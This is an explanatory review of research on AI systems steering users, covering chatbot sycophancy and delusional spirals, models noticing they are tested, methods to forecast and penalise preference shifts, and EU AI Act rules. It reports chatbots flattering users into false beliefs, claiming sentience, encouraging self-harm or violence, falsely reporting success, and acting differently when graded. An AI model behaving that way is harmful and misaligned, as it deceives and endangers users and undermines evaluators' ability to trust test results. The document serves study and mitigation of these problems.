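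A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The model rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential of any kind, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

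The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of potential, conversations classified as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, since many of those users had expressed regret. But it was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, since people who believe a flattering falsehood have no reason to rate it poorly.

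This is the best evidence that some real feedback can be gamed, but it isn't conclusive. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Someone looking for reassurance might tend to give a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot says. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not simply reflect a habit of rating relationship advice more highly than computer code. Ratings can also miss later regret, because a user whose relationship ends after she sends a message drafted by Claude may never return to change her rating.

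Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 candidate replies to each, and checked which ones the model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. The preference model therefore did not show the apparent bias found in users' ratings, but it gave little protection against disempowering replies.

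In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Much of the increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the mix of people who used Claude and rated its replies may also have changed. The researchers do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

### Logs of delusional spirals

The most serious reports concern people who became deluded during long exchanges with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human checkers 78% of the time.

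The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged the user in 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures).

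Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, were followed by more than twice as many further messages as others. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience were followed by over 50% more. Such messages may keep people talking, but a person who is lonely or already absorbed in the relationship might both draw out romantic replies and stay longer, which would produce the same pattern even if the replies had no effect. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but could not account for the user's state of mind.

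The logs can't show what caused the delusions either. Everyone in the study had reportedly suffered harm, so the study has no comparison group of people who received similar replies and stayed well, or who became deluded without a chatbot. The logs also leave out most of what was happening in users' lives, and the researchers had no official diagnoses. Even if the replies made the delusions worse, the logs don't show whether the chatbots learned to write such replies from thumbs-up marks, annotators' choices, fiction in their training data, or the user's own instructions. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for research that can test causes.

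A correlation could still affect training. If a company rewarded continued conversation, a reward model fitted to these logs would give high scores to romantic replies and claims of sentience, because long conversations followed them. The chatbot would then learn to produce more of these replies, whether or not they had kept anyone talking. The paper notes that chatbot providers often say they do not optimise for time spent.

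### How companies test newer models

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests of emotional reliance and mental health that it added for an October 2025 update to GPT-5. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.) According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often also train models on artificial examples based on written principles, although human feedback remains central.

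Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on a group of tests that included user wellbeing. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, though Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its own website. Anthropic reports mixed results for the later Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which also cover wellbeing.

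OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and found that it responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Real requests are more likely than quiz questions to contain the clues that trigger targeted behaviour. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on. But if only a few users are gameable, the sample has to include enough of them, and the graders have to recognise subtle manipulation, which the judge in the booking experiment failed to do.

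A model may also behave differently when it expects to be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Good results on a sycophancy test are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversations if it can tell when it is being tested.

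## How can unwanted steering be detected and reduced?

Tests that grade a chatbot's replies before release can miss changes in people that build up over months. Researchers have proposed forecasting such changes from logs, looking for signs of steering in users' behaviour, and training systems in ways that don't reward steering. All of these methods require deciding which changes in people are unwanted.

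### Forecasting preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that a company forecast how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The company already has records of the *slates* (lists of items) that earlier recommenders showed and of what people chose from them. The records don't contain preferences, so the method infers them from the choices. It represents a person's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a list $x$ of the same length. The product $x^\top u_t$ is the value of the item to that person at that moment. A *choice model*, which the designers must supply, links preferences to choices:

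$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t} \quad \text{for items } x \text{ in the slate } s_t .$$

People usually pick what they value most, and a larger $\beta$ makes their choices more predictable.

A neural network estimates a person's next preferences from their past slates and choices. The choice model turns this estimate into a probability for each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit what people chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a program gets a slate from it, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the person's history, and repeats. The forecast is the average over many such runs.

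To judge the forecast, the researchers list some *safe shifts*, which are changes they are willing to trust, and measure how far the new recommender departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item a user chooses at time $t$ under the new recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what the user wants at that time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have wanted after a safe shift. Suppose a user values conspiracy videos at 0.9 but would have valued them at 0.2 after a safe shift. Each conspiracy video they choose adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the distance.

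Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change from a person's initial preferences. The other, which they call the *natural* shift, is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, and they use it to approximate having no recommender. A company can also use both in training by rewarding the recommender for items that people would have valued under either safe shift, as well as for items they value now.

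### The simulated test

Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°, and move towards the preferences the user expects future slates to satisfy. Users choose most predictably at 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement by shifting their preferences there. With random recommendations, their preferences drift the other way, towards 80°.

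The table shows the value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

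The penalised recommender had the highest total. The short-sighted recommender's total was 40% lower than that, and the long-horizon recommender's was 35% lower than the short-sighted one's. The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would originally have found worthless. Its distance from their initial preferences was 7.57, compared with 3.72 for the short-sighted recommender.

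The penalised recommender's high total is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. The paper describes the loss in engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. Few companies like YouTube would voluntarily accept such a loss, because gains of under 1% matter to them.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. The researchers also trained recommenders against a user model learned from a log, as a company would have to. The unpenalised recommender's true total was then 3.36, but the user model's estimate was 7.17. The penalised recommender's estimate was 15.15, close to its true total of 15.52. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the most harmful recommender, and made it look safer than it was. The estimates for the penalised recommenders were still well above those for the unpenalised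 ones, which may be enough for a first screening.

### What the forecast assumes

The method depends on the choice model. If people click on a video because it is at the top of the page, a choice model that ignores position will treat the click as a sign of taste. In simulations, the forecasts stayed fairly accurate when the choice model was moderately wrong, but got worse as the error grew. A company can compare choice models by how well they predict choices set aside for testing. However, different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, and then testing on choices can't show which preferences are real.

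The log also had two advantages that most companies' logs lack. In half of it, the recommender showed the random recommender's own slate 80% of the time, and in the other half, it picked at random among slates dominated by one kind of content. The log therefore contained plenty of evidence about the random baseline, and no hidden factor had influenced both the slates and users' choices.

A new recommender creates histories that the log doesn't contain. The simulated sessions lasted only ten steps, while a real recommender may influence someone for years. Even in these short sessions, forecasts of what existing users would have wanted under a different recommender were less accurate than the other forecasts. Carroll and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between that recommender and those in the log. Pessimism could keep a recommender closer to the log, but a company most needs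 forecasts for recommenders that go beyond it.

### Which changes people would endorse

The distance measures how much a recommender changes people, but not whether they welcome the change. Someone might be delighted to discover jazz through a music app, but random recommendations probably would not have had the same effect, so the discovery increases the distance and looks like unwanted steering.

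*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that no method can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would presumably welcome a recipe app changing his taste. People also care how a change comes about. They may accept one that results from their own exploration but reject the same change if someone else engineered it.

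This seems a fair criticism of the distance, since two people with identical forecasts could feel differently about them. It is less clear how to learn meta-preferences, because clicks reveal little about them. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people. An app could warn users how a recommendation might affect them, as film ratings do, or show them what it has inferred ("you like 1970s musicals") and let them correct it. Such warnings would need the same uncertain forecasts. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences and then steer them with their permission. They consider meta-preferences fairly stable, though. In their example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch, but not the wish to be healthy. Their essay includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how well any of this would work.

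Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the difficulty remains even if everyone's preferences are known. In their example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. The best policy depends on which Bob is the judge:

| Judge | Best policy | Problem |
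|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Show conspiracies if there are at least three steps (−100 + 100 + 100) | Overrides his original wishes |
| Bob at the end | Show conspiracies even if there is only one step | Rewards any influence he later approves of |
| Bob at the start | Show none | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Every possible Bob, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Rules out most useful influence |

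The paper compares eight such objectives and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. It still offers some reason for hope, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

### Auditing behaviour

An auditor could also look for steering in what people do. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed an audit based on two laboratory tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues used: a choice between two options and a test of holding back a response. They fitted recurrent networks with only four hidden units to people's choices. They then calculated where each network's predictions would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing an option and getting no reward. This point is called an *attractor*.

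In the choice task, the no-reward attractor was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when a learned adversary controlled the rewards. If these are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. In the other task, the attractor for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32. People's attractors before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted the manipulation were nearly indifferent beforehand.

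The proposed audit fits a network to each user's log, finds the attractor the network settles into without rewards, and flags users whose attractor has drifted outside the natural range. It could catch reward schedules, like those in the Choice Engineering Competition, that a simple count of rewards would miss.

Two laboratory tasks are a narrow basis for auditing a social media feed. A feed offers thousands of items instead of two, and it is often unclear whether a person found a given video rewarding. The audit also needs a natural range measured in people whom no system has steered, who may be hard to find among a platform's users. Drift also doesn't imply harm, because a learner who has happily formed a habit of practising might show it too.

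False alarms would be another problem. Suppose a platform steers 1,000 of its million users, and the audit catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 900 users correctly and 49,950 wrongly. Comparing groups of users would be more reliable than accusing a platform based on individual cases. A company could also misuse the method to predict which users are susceptible and target them.

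### Shortening the horizon

The simplest way to weaken the incentive to steer is to reward a system only for immediate responses, but Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why this helps only partly. A system with a short horizon can't learn influence that takes longer than that horizon, and influence that lowers reward at first has less time to make up the loss. For example, a system with a two-step horizon gains nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Conversely, they prove that in a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the average reward afterward is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

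But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but loses some of the user's trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will favor it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces slow kinds of influence but encourages quick ones, and short-horizon recommenders can still narrow people's tastes.

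### Giving no credit for influence

A system can keep a long horizon if its training ignores rewards that it obtains by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a feature of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to damage on purpose. Political beliefs are one example. They score an action $a$ by the reward it would bring if the delicate feature $Z$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

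$$\mathcal{U}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\; Z_{\bar a},\; a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for later actions. Suppose a guilt-inducing reminder gets 20% of learners to practise tonight and leaves them uneasy, so 40% practise tomorrow. A friendly reminder gets 25% tonight and 30% tomorrow. Ordinary training prefers guilt, by 0.60 lessons to 0.55. If unease is delicate and the default is a friendly reminder, the guilt-inducing message gets credit for only 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 lessons, and the friendly one wins.

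The method removes the incentive to cause unease, but it can still cause unease as a side effect. If the guilt-inducing message got 27% tonight, for example, it would win by 0.57 to 0.55 and make learners uneasy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require a delicate feature to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In their example, this condition fails because the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising. They know of no general way to prove that a feature is stable.

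A system trained this way will also take advantage of harm that has already occurred. In the paper's toy example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a shorter path for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. The paper presents this as sensible adaptation. In the reminder app, the same behavior would mean exploiting unease that learners already felt.

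Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where training regularly copies the best of 20 recommenders. They ranked the recommenders as though users' interests had stayed the same, or had changed as they would under random recommendations. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted because simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, even when a recommender picks at random. The experiment also helps explain why rotating recommenders among copies of the site had worked poorly. Rotation slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

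No experiment on real people can measure these path-specific effects over several steps, because nobody can send learners a guilt-inducing message and keep them as calm as if they had received a friendly one. Designers therefore need a simulator that models causes and effects correctly, and they must decide which features are delicate. A company could also bring the incentive back by choosing among several such systems based on their engagement in live tests.

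### Penalising change

A penalty for departing from a baseline, like the one in the 2022 simulation, discourages side effects as well as deliberate influence, but it also discourages good changes. Carroll and colleagues observe in their survey of manipulation that measuring change from people's initial state would penalize a news app for keeping its readers informed. Using how people would change on their own as the baseline avoids some of this, but still discourages helping them improve faster.

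The weight of the penalty also matters. A small penalty won't deter a system when it gains more from influencing people than it loses to the penalty. Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that the other extreme, a strict ban on changing people, leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. Such a ban would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot useless, since their purpose is to change people.

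### Randomised actions and holdout groups

Randomising some actions gives a company records in which the probability of each action is known, and makes forecasts of preference shifts more reliable, though users get a few worse recommendations. But if an app randomises each evening's message separately, the log will mostly show the effects of single messages, not of sending the same message many evenings in a row.

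A company can measure the effect of a whole policy with a long-run *holdout group*, a randomly chosen set of users who stay on an older or simpler policy for months while everyone else gets the new one. At the end, it can give both groups the same recommendations, as Google did with ads, to isolate the lasting effects.

On a platform with ten million users, a 1% holdout group would have 100,000 members. If the new policy raised engagement by 1%, withholding it from this group would lower total engagement by about 0.01%. Suppose 5,000 people in the holdout group and 5,000 people outside it answer a survey about what they want. The difference between the two groups' average answers would have a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, so the company could usually detect an average shift of 0.06 standard deviations or more.

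Comparing averages could still miss serious harm to a few people. If the policy shifted 2% of users by half a standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. Examining vulnerable groups separately would help, but the company would have to know in advance who was vulnerable. People who quit in disgust won't answer the survey, so the company should also compare how many people left each group. The older policy may also steer people, in which case the comparison shows only how much more or less the new one steers them. Friends and creators react to the new policy, so the holdout group doesn't show what the platform would be like without it.

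### Asking people later

A company could instead reward a system based on whether people say, weeks later, that it served them well. This would penalise clickbait and flattery that people come to regret. This approach fails when the system changes the standard by which people judge it. In the 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied.

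Asking people whether a system influenced them is also unreliable. They may not know how the system works, and Carroll and colleagues note that the question itself can prompt people to answer yes. A company might do better to record people's aims at the start, such as spending less than half an hour a day on an app, and compare them with their later behaviour and answers. This would detect Alice's case, but it wouldn't show whether she was manipulated or changed her mind. For chatbots, developers can also filter the training data, though the results described earlier were mixed.

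### What the law requires

The EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques can cover steering that nobody intended. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all hold for the Act's ban on manipulative AI to apply. Someone must market, deploy or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique,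 the behaviour and the harm.

The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as covering techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or "objectively aim" to do so, so the word "purposefully" may not exclude tactics that a system learned by itself. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate preventive and mitigating measures. A company could therefore cite its forecasts of preference shifts and its use of a holdout group in its defence. But if those checks had revealed a problem and the company had released the system anyway, they would presumably count against it. Courts may still read the Act differently.

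The chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist's gambling in experiments by Williams and colleagues could plausibly fall under the Act's general ban if a company deployed it, because the potential harm is severe. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One of the guidelines' examples is a toy that keeps children engaged by setting them increasingly risky challenges. The general ban can also cover other kinds of vulnerability. A recommender that gradually shifts people's taste in music would almost certainly not cause enough harm to fall under either ban. Regulators can consider cumulative effects, scale and duration, but they would need evidence that the recommender had caused the harm, and the company usually holds the logs.

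Learned deception by chatbots is harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines exempt misleading output that results from hallucination (a model's unintended fabrications) if the provider has warned users about it. But a chatbot could also learn to claim that a failed booking succeeded because users rewarded that claim. This could look much like hallucination from outside, so telling them apart would require evidence from training.

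The Act also gained new bans on 2 December 2026. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026) says they cover AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material, so they don't extend the rules on steering. They are in the same article as the ban on manipulation, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching them as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

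Other EU laws have lower thresholds than the AI Act's ban in some respects. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use personal data fairly. How these rules fit with the ban is still partly unclear.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the AI Act exempts research, development and testing before a system goes on the market, except for testing in the real world. A company may therefore train a manipulative policy on old logs and study it in simulation, but the exemption ends when it tries the policy on real users.
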